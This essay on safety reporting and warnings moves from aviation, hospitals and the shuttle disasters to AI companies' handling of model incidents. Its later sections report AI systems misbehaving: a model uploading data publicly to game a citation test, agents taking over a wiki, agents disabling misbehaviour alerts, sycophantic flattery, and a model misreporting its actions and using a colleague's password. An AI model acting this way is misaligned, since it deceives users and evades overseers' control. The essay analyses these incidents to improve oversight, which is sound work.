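| Team | Failures | Chance that someone reports a failure | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 200 | 15% | 30 |

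An executive who sees only the reports will think that team A has twice as many failures as team B, when it has half as many. If the executive then asks both teams to lower their numbers, the quickest way to comply is to stop reporting. And if a new manager persuades team B to report 45 per cent of its failures, its total will triple to 90 even though the team is having no more failures than before.

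A team that reports few failures may be safer than other teams, or it may report a smaller share of its failures. To find out which, someone needs to estimate the number of failures without relying on reports. For example, an auditor could read a random sample of the team's logs and find 20 failures, of which the team had reported three. That would suggest that the team reports very roughly 15 per cent of its failures.

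In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but the units where staff thought more highly of their nurse managers had more recorded errors. Edmondson suspected that staff in these units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and found that those with more recorded errors tended to be more open.

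The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made, so it can't show that the better-led units were safer. But a hospital that rewarded the units with the fewest recorded errors might well have rewarded those whose staff were most afraid to report errors.

Report counts are hard to interpret in aviation too. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA described the surge as a "positive indication" of a healthy safety culture. It may have been, but more flying would also have produced more reports, and by NASA's own figures the 2023 total was slightly below that of 2019.

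The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, saw its reports fall from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests several possible reasons, including better weather, safer flying and less willingness to report. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a decline as an encouraging sign, though the foundation planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". NASA, by contrast, took a rise in reports as good news. Both interpretations may be right, but the number of reports alone could not confirm either.

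### What went wrong in hospitals

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems with less success, partly because staff don't report most of what goes wrong. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In most of the missing cases, staff had not thought of the event as something they should report, so fear was apparently not the main reason for the gap.

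Hospitals also received too many reports to use well. Carl Macrae, a researcher who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, criticised the hospitals' approach in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). He thought health care had copied airlines in collecting reports but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible, and their systems filled with familiar events that nobody had time to examine. Managers then treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. Macrae wanted hospitals to concentrate on the incidents that could teach them something new, and to involve staff in working out what to change.

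A nurse who reports the same faulty pump three times and hears nothing has good reason not to report it again. Poor analysis therefore leads to fewer reports, and the staff who have reported most often may be the most likely to stop.

ASRS avoids some of these problems by deciding early which reports deserve close study. In 2023 it received about 408 reports every working day, and it could hardly have investigated them all in depth. Its monthly newsletter also gives reporters some evidence that people use what they send. The newsletter prints extracts from reports with the lessons to draw from them, and NASA says it typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. All of this costs money, because it takes experienced staff to spot the unusual report among hundreds of ordinary ones. A company that sets up an online form without hiring anyone to read the results is likely to repeat the hospitals'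 experience.

### What counts as a near miss for a model

Some near misses at an AI company are human mistakes, such as almost releasing a model without its safeguards. Others begin with something a model does. A practical definition of this second kind is a case where the model took a step that would have caused serious harm if one safeguard or lucky circumstance had been different.

A case published by OpenAI shows how much may depend on luck. In October 2025 the company was testing how well a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public file-sharing site and tried to cite that. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the upload succeeded but the citation failed. The file contained research data, but if it had contained medical records, uploading it would have been a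 serious breach of privacy. A manager who saw only that the model had failed to cheat might have recorded the test as a success for the safeguards.

An alarming act in a test is a near miss only if it could have caused harm. Developers build tests to elicit attempts to break out of a sandbox, and an attempt inside a properly closed sandbox endangers nobody, though it is useful evidence of what the model tends to do. If the engineers have accidentally left the sandbox connected to the internet, the same attempt could damage somebody else's systems. Reports therefore need to describe the state of the safeguards as well as what the model did.

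A single report about a model is also more valuable than one about a pilot. One pilot's misreading of a sign may never recur, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same tendency. Engineers can also repeat the task many times, changing one detail at a time, to find out what prompted the behaviour. Aviation investigators can't repeat a flight with the same crew and weather. Results will vary, and a model may behave differently if it detects the test, but repetition should still reveal more than one incident can.

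OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a process the company set up for such cases in September 2026. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. An incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, so the process covers near misses. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened and decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones.

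The targets are an improvement, since the public learned of the October 2025 upload only eleven months later. But the cases without a deadline are probably the ones that matter most. OpenAI also has the roles of both NASA and the airline, because it employs the person who reports, owns the model and decides what outsiders hear. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it, reasoning that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour they had already reported. OpenAI would still make that decision under the new framework, though it might decide differently.

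### When monitors file the reports

AI companies also have a source of reports that aviation lacked in 1976. Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, review what other models do and flag anything suspicious. Embarrassment and worry about bonuses can keep employees from raising concerns but don't affect monitors, so one might expect monitors to solve the problem of underreporting.

Monitors miss fewer of the things they were designed to detect, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose a company runs a model a million times and it does something dangerous in 100 of those runs. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The safety team receives 10,089 alerts, of which about one in 112 is real. The team can raise the threshold for an alert, but the monitor will then miss more of the dangerous runs. The number of alerts therefore depends partly on a setting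 an engineer chose, and it may jump after an update to the monitor even if the model has not changed.

Monitors can also search old records for a newly recognised hazard. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic found four incidents of its models reaching outside systems. No team of people could have read that many transcripts. But such a search finds only what its designers thought to look for, and it would not have found the evaluator's time-outs unless someone had already suspected the tool. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents had weakened and switched off some of the company's alerts. People who notice odd results are therefore useful even at a company that monitors everything.

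Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources. It included incidents from both internal tests and real use, and counted failed as well as successful attempts to get round safeguards. Some of the tests were designed to provoke this behaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm.

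We can tell little from the figure about how often models misbehave, because nobody has published the number of runs it came from. The sources told Mills that companies each carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, one run in ten went wrong if the total was 300,000 runs, but only one in a thousand if it was 30 million. The figure also doesn't show that models are getting worse, since the companies had begun looking much harder for incidents after the summer's break-ins. A company that records more incidents than another may just have better monitors.

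But the report is good evidence of a practical problem. AI companies, like the hospitals, may already be collecting more incidents than they can learn from. If each of 30,000 incidents takes half an hour to read and classify, eight people would need about a year, or 15,000 hours in total, before anyone investigated any causes. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's review had not been as fast as the company would have liked.

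One remedy is to study fewer incidents in more depth. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this, and found elements of both in 25. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, but it lets readers compare cases, much as NASA's coding does.

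Companies could also automate the classification of reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying incidents from a public database. If the models prove reliable, they could do the first sorting and leave people more time for unusual cases. Companies would still have to check the results, especially if a model were classifying the misbehaviour of closely related models.

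### Sharing between companies

AI companies have no equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The closest thing is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members can share information about flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and outsiders don't know how much the companies use it. It might cover a fault in a testing tool, such as a time-out, but a company's lawyers might decide that the fault was too minor to count.

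*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with each other, governments and outside experts. OpenAI says it wants to develop common disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. These plans mostly concern what companies disclose. ASRS lets individual pilots report without their airline's permission, and an AI version that accepted reports only from companies would miss anything managers decided to leave out.

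The incidents that Anthropic found suggest how sharing reports between companies could help. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web had earlier reported breaches at three labs that used one vendor. This looks similar to the approach to Dulles, where one airline knew about a hazard that the others also faced. It is not clear whether the first company understood its own case early enough for a warning to have helped the others.

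An independent body would find it harder to keep AI companies anonymous than NASA does to keep pilots anonymous. There are thousands of flights a day, so NASA can usually hide a crew's identity by removing a few details from a report. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual incident might identify the company. These companies also compete, and a report about how a model escaped its sandbox could show competitors how the company trains it.

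The body could avoid some of this by describing the hazard but not the incident. For example, it could warn that one version of a widely used testing tool stops runs early and records them as failures by the model. That would be enough for other companies to check their own scores, without the body revealing which company found the fault or how close it had come to releasing its model.

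## Why organisations discount warnings they have received

A warning about a faulty testing tool helps only if the companies that receive it rerun their tests. They may instead discuss it properly and decide that it changes nothing. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented cases of this. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers told the people responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets that the weather was too cold to launch. The shuttle launched the next day and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

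### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring was supposed to stop it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings.

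Engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. A 1977 test showed that pressure inside a booster bent the joint open, although Thiokol had expected it to close more tightly. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, sent their superior two memos about the problem. In the second, dated January 1979, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

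On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) into a primary ring. Nobody ever found worse damage on a primary ring in that type of joint. But the shuttle had landed safely, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In late 1982, after further tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was unreliable once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued.

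When later flights came back with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They had some grounds for this, because in tests a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the damage of 1981. But the tests could not show why gas was reaching the rings, or whether it would do more damage next time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, made this objection in a passage quoted in *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer. The design had not allowed for any erosion, so Feynman saw each case as a warning that the equipment might depart even further from what its designers expected.

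In July 1985 NASA imposed a launch constraint after an inspection showed that gas had got past the primary O-ring in another type of joint and damaged the secondary one. The constraint formally barred flights until the problem was resolved or the constraint was waived. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

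### The teleconference

The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C). After that flight, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found grease between the rings that was black with soot. He believed that cold had made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

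On the evening of 27 January, 34 people at three sites joined a conference call. Boisjoly presented his evidence, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said that he couldn't and that he had been trying to get the necessary data since October. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, nevertheless recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

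According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy rejected the reasoning. He was widely quoted as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that he may have used some of those words, but that it was reasonable to point out that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 launches without it. The testimony also records that George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

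Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained the problem again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. By Boisjoly's account, a senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

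Normally, Thiokol had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "the roles kind of switched", and his team tried to prove that the boosters would fail. Nobody knew whether an O-ring at 26°F would seal in time. That uncertainty would usually have been a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch because Lund's team could not prove the boosters would fail. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that even the accident would not have proved a prediction that every joint would fail in the cold, because five had held.

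Thiokol's evidence was also stronger than anyone on the call realised. The argument over temperature had focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The commission later published one plot of only those flights and another that included the flights without damage. The second plot showed ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Anyone could have drawn it before the launch, and it would have given Boisjoly at least part of the answer he was asked for.

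### Rule-breaking or a shared belief

The simplest explanation is that managers knew the danger and broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The commission concluded something close to this. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but neither told senior officials nor acted promptly.

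Some of the evidence is hard to explain any other way. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about rough seas that might stop ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention that he had just spent more than two hours discussing whether the boosters would work.

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who studied both shuttle accidents, offers a different explanation in a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006). She thinks managers and engineers largely followed the rules, and that this helped convince them the shuttle was safe. The phone call fits her account well. NASA's launch rules required a discussion of the weather in the recovery area, so Mulloy reported it. The rules set no limit on the temperature of the joints, so in his view there was no violation to report, only a technical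 issue that his own level of management had resolved.

Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from expected performance because earlier departures did no harm. Engineers examined the first damaged ring, calculated that the joint could tolerate more damage, and approved the next flight. That decision became a precedent. The shuttle had problems with many parts on every mission, so one more caused little alarm. Some flights came back with little or no damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

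Money and deadlines were part of why NASA discounted warnings. Its goals were sometimes too ambitious, and Congress and the White House constantly left it without enough resources to meet them. Vaughan notes that NASA stopped flights for clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. It was much less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

Her account explains why the engineers went along for so long, which the simple story does not. Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, meaning those within past experience. Her account is less convincing about the final night, when he and his colleagues said plainly that the launch was outside that experience. Normalisation may explain why their managers found the warning easy to dismiss, but the managers still chose to reverse the recommendation when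 no engineer who spoke supported doing so.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a few managers broke the rules, NASA could replace them. If Vaughan is right, their replacements would inherit the same precedents and paperwork and would probably make similar decisions.

### Structural secrecy

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's divisions and ranks can keep people who could intervene from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and the higher levels depended on the project teams for both the data and its interpretation. Once a team had decided that O-ring damage was acceptable, it passed that conclusion to the next level with few of the doubts.

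Even a two-hour argument could disappear in this way. When William Lucas, Marshall's director, asked about the matter at five the next morning, his staff told him that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather, but that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Because he said this after the disaster, his testimony is better evidence of how little he had heard than of what he would have done. The commission also found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call, so the people whose job was to ask awkward questions heard nothing.

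The evaluator's doubts about the time-outs could disappear just as easily if a team lead summarised them as "some tool errors, under review" and the executives read only that testing was complete.

### What recurred with Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The design did not permit foam to come off, but foam had been coming off since the first flight in 1981. NASA had always expected to replace some damaged heat-protection tiles after each mission, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter. Vaughan found no trail of memos from worried engineers in this case.

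This time NASA had 16 days between the strike and the landing. Engineers wanted satellite images of the wing, but managers blocked the requests because they had not come through the proper channels. Taking the images would also have meant turning the shuttle, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed an important later launch. The managers believed the foam was harmless, so they saw no reason to accept a delay.

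With Columbia, managers again expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and this time they also denied them images that might have proved it. The managers' confidence rested partly on the opinion of one influential colleague. After Challenger, NASA had included engineers at every level of its launch reviews and started tracking anomalies over time. But it classified foam loss as a maintenance issue, so it could hardly track it as a danger.

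### How people judge a near miss

Shuttle managers were not unusually careless. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how other people react when luck prevents a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward some of them for being lucky.

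In a second set of studies, only some participants learned of earlier near misses before making a risky decision. In one experiment, students operated a simulated rover day by day. They had estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged, and their payoffs depended on their results. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so they may not have simply learned from the evidence that the danger was smaller than they thought.

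A short run of good outcomes is poor evidence about a rare disaster. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79 per cent chance (0.99^24) of happening if the engineers were right, so it did very little to show whose estimate was correct. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

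A near miss can make people more complacent or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes threatening homes and cruises, and about a storm approaching an oil rig. Participants had varying amounts of real experience with such hazards. Those who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

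After the cold flight of January 1985, the joint could accurately be described as having worked, because the secondary ring stopped the gas, or as having let gas past the primary ring, so that a part NASA no longer counted as a backup had saved the crew. Lund was still using the first description when he testified after the accident that the gas "had been caught."

Suppose a company has released three models that it tested with a faulty tool, and none has caused trouble. Someone might write that the tool has supported three safe releases. It would be more useful to record that the company has released three models without knowing what they could do, and that nothing has happened yet. The company could require its staff to write the log entry this way.

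These experiments mostly tested individuals making decisions about imagined or simulated events, so they can't show how large the effect is in a real organisation. NASA's own records provide some evidence. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research led by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of its projects. Columbia flew in a period when NASA recorded few near misses. As with any count of reports, though, a change in what people noticed is hard to separate from a change in what happened.

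### Who has to prove what

Humility, in the sense of acting on the possibility that one is wrong, depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Four days before a launch, a manager might ask the evaluator to show that time-outs in an evaluation affected its score. The evaluator can't do this without a three-day rerun, so the launch goes ahead by default. If the manager instead asks the launch team to show that the score is valid despite the time-outs, the same lack of evidence becomes a reason to do the rerun.

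Humility also means giving weak evidence some weight. Boisjoly had soot, photographs and an engineer's sense of how rubber behaves, and Marshall wanted numbers. Wanting numbers is sensible, but accepting only numbers favours whatever the organisation already measures. It would be better to require less certainty when the part in question has no backup than when being wrong would do little harm.

Teams that work together need to hear about each other's internal disagreements. Thiokol's engineers disagreed with their managers, but NASA received a single recommendation. Asking whether anyone on a call objects is a poor safeguard, since the people most likely to object have just lost the argument in front of their bosses. A company could instead attach dissenting views to the recommendation, with reasons, in the dissenters' own words, so that executives know they are settling a dispute.

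*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, says organisations should accept and reward "curmudgeons", whom it describes as pathologically critical thinkers. Such people may notice a good deal that others miss, but colleagues soon learn to ignore someone who objects to everything, and are usually right to do so.

### Most warnings are false alarms

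Kroll and colleagues also argue that the hazards behind Challenger, Chernobyl and similar disasters were well known beforehand. One objection is that investigators work backwards from the accident, so they find the one memo that was right and have no reason to read the hundreds that were wrong. Vaughan herself warns against judging the shuttle decisions this way. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who wrote for the same NASA volume, adds that the agency fails in its mission if the shuttle never launches, just as it does when there is an accident.

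Suppose engineers raise 1,000 concerns over several years, and ten of them point to faults that would each cause a fatal accident. The managers could follow either of two rules:

| Rule | Fatal faults caught | Fatal faults missed | Needless delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only if someone proves the danger | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Delay until someone shows it is safe | 9 | 1 | 300 |

Under the first rule, managers dismiss 993 concerns and are right about 985 of them. They could truthfully claim to be right 99 per cent of the time, but the other eight concerns would still end in fatal accidents. Under the second rule, 300 of the 309 delays achieve nothing, and the managers may well conclude that their engineers are alarmists.

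So managers who dismissed a warning that proved correct were not necessarily foolish, and neither were engineers who raised many false alarms. Moving from the first rule to the second prevents seven accidents but causes 295 more needless delays, or about 42 for each accident prevented. Most people would accept that many delays to protect a crewed spacecraft, but not to prevent a fault that merely annoys customers.

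Challenger's managers also had information at the time that should have set this warning apart from most others. It concerned a part that NASA had classified as having no backup, the launch would be 27 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any before it, and the company that built the boosters had initially recommended against launching. Few of the thousand concerns would have all three.

Managers can also reduce needless delays by checking a concern before deciding on a long delay. If a quick test could clear 270 of the 300 harmless concerns, only 30 would cause a needless long delay. Satellite images of Columbia's wing would have been a check of this kind. An evaluator worried about time-outs might need only an afternoon to repeat ten of the failed runs with a longer time limit. If the model then stops at the same point, the tool probably did not cause the failures, but if it continues and completes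 the attack, the company has good reason to spend three days on the full test.

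## How warnings were weighed in AI release decisions

AI companies have published far less about their releases than investigators published about Challenger. But outsiders know roughly who had doubts about three OpenAI releases, what the company had to weigh against those doubts, and what happened next. In May 2024, staff complained that they had too little time to test a model. In April 2025, testers had a vague feeling that an update was wrong. In September 2026, the company's own test results counted against a model, the only one of the three releases that OpenAI held back.

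### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which has since been revised. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date. The testers completed the work in one week, despite complaints from employees.

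These employees objected that the company was treating its own safety procedure as an afterthought. They were not warning that GPT-4o was dangerous, and many expected it to pass its safety tests. Objections to procedure are hard to win just before a launch, because nobody can point to the harm that a second week of testing would prevent.

In OpenAI's reply, a member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them, though he accepted that the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds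 of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. OpenAI has also said that more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model's risks, although at least some of their findings concerned earlier versions.

The fallback plan was a good idea because a tested substitute makes a bad result much easier to accept. When the only alternative to launching a model is cancelling the launch, everyone involved has a reason to explain away a bad result. But the plan depended on something clearly alarming turning up within the week. An evaluator who noticed unexplained time-outs on the fourth day and needed three days to rerun the test would have had no time to analyse the new results. The Safety Advisory Group, which had to review the findings, knew in advance that it would have little time too.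 A week may therefore have been long enough to finish the planned tests but not to follow up anything odd.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a company can easily cancel one. It probably did more harm through its effect on staff. Employees who are invited before testing begins can reasonably conclude that the release date is fixed and that raising doubts would be futile.

OpenAI released the model in May as planned. No catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that the tests were adequate, because even the employees who complained had expected the model to be safe. The complaints may have had more effect on later plans. The team member said he and his colleagues had decided "Let's not do it again", and the company promised to allow more time in future.

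### The update that flattered its users

Eleven months later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. The company describes a warning it had received and says that launching was "the wrong call".

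The fault came from training. To update the model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

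A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The total depends on how much weight approval gets:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

A change that raises the weight to 30 per cent looks harmless because training still favours honesty. But several such changes together could raise it to 50 per cent, at which point training starts to favour flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would not see this.

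Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that it felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it.

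OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of what it called "subjective flags", and it chose to launch. The company's account uses "we" throughout, so outsiders still don't know who made the decision or whether the testers had a chance to argue their case.

### Why a number beat a judgement

The A/B test appealed to anyone who had to justify the decision because it produced figures from real users. The testers had a feeling they couldn't quite explain, which put them in much the same position as Boisjoly when his colleagues asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings.

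But the A/B test only measured whether people liked the model, partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also just added this kind of feedback to the training. A good result was therefore to be expected, because the company was testing the update partly on what it had been trained to do. Testing more users would have made the result more precise, but it still would not have shown whether the model was too flattering.

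Some invented figures show how little the trial could reveal about sycophancy. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and users like 90 per cent of these flawed updates and 80 per cent of the sound ones. A successful trial then raises the chance of a problem only from 10 to 11 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the flawed updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones, their unease raises the chance further, to 27 per cent. At that level, it would be worth spending a few more days on a routine update before sending it to everyone.

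This calculation depends on testers being uneasy about flawed updates more often than about sound ones. OpenAI can't tell whether they are from its review of a single launch, but it could find out by asking testers to write down their doubts before every launch and checking later how many proved correct.

Managers could also override the testers' doubts from the vibe check without breaking any rule. OpenAI had "blocking" evaluations that could stop a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

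OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and improves the safeguards as problems appear, is reasonable when the company can undo the harm by restoring an old version. One could argue that it worked here, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI argues in the review that real-world use helps it find subtle faults that tests miss. But restoring the old version would not have undone decisions that users had already made. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led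 one in 100,000 of them into a serious mistake, 5,000 people would have been affected.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

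The new rule on blocking is the most important of these changes, because testers' doubts can now count without a number to support them. However, OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objection is serious enough. A manager could consider the testers' unease, launch anyway, and still have followed the rule.

Outside observers still had reason to welcome the review. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage, which engineers write to explain how a failure got past their checks. OpenAI did the same for a fault in a model's personality, and made a promise that outsiders could use to judge its later launches.

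### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model described its own actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

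The evidence for release was that GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models when a task became difficult, an improvement customers would value. OpenAI calls this tendency to give up laziness. Jain described the decision as a trade-off. If a user asks for an update to a booking system and the model lacks access to one file, a lazy model stops and says so, while a more persistent one may look for another way in and use a colleague's password if it finds one. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can encourage both the useful persistence and the unauthorized access.

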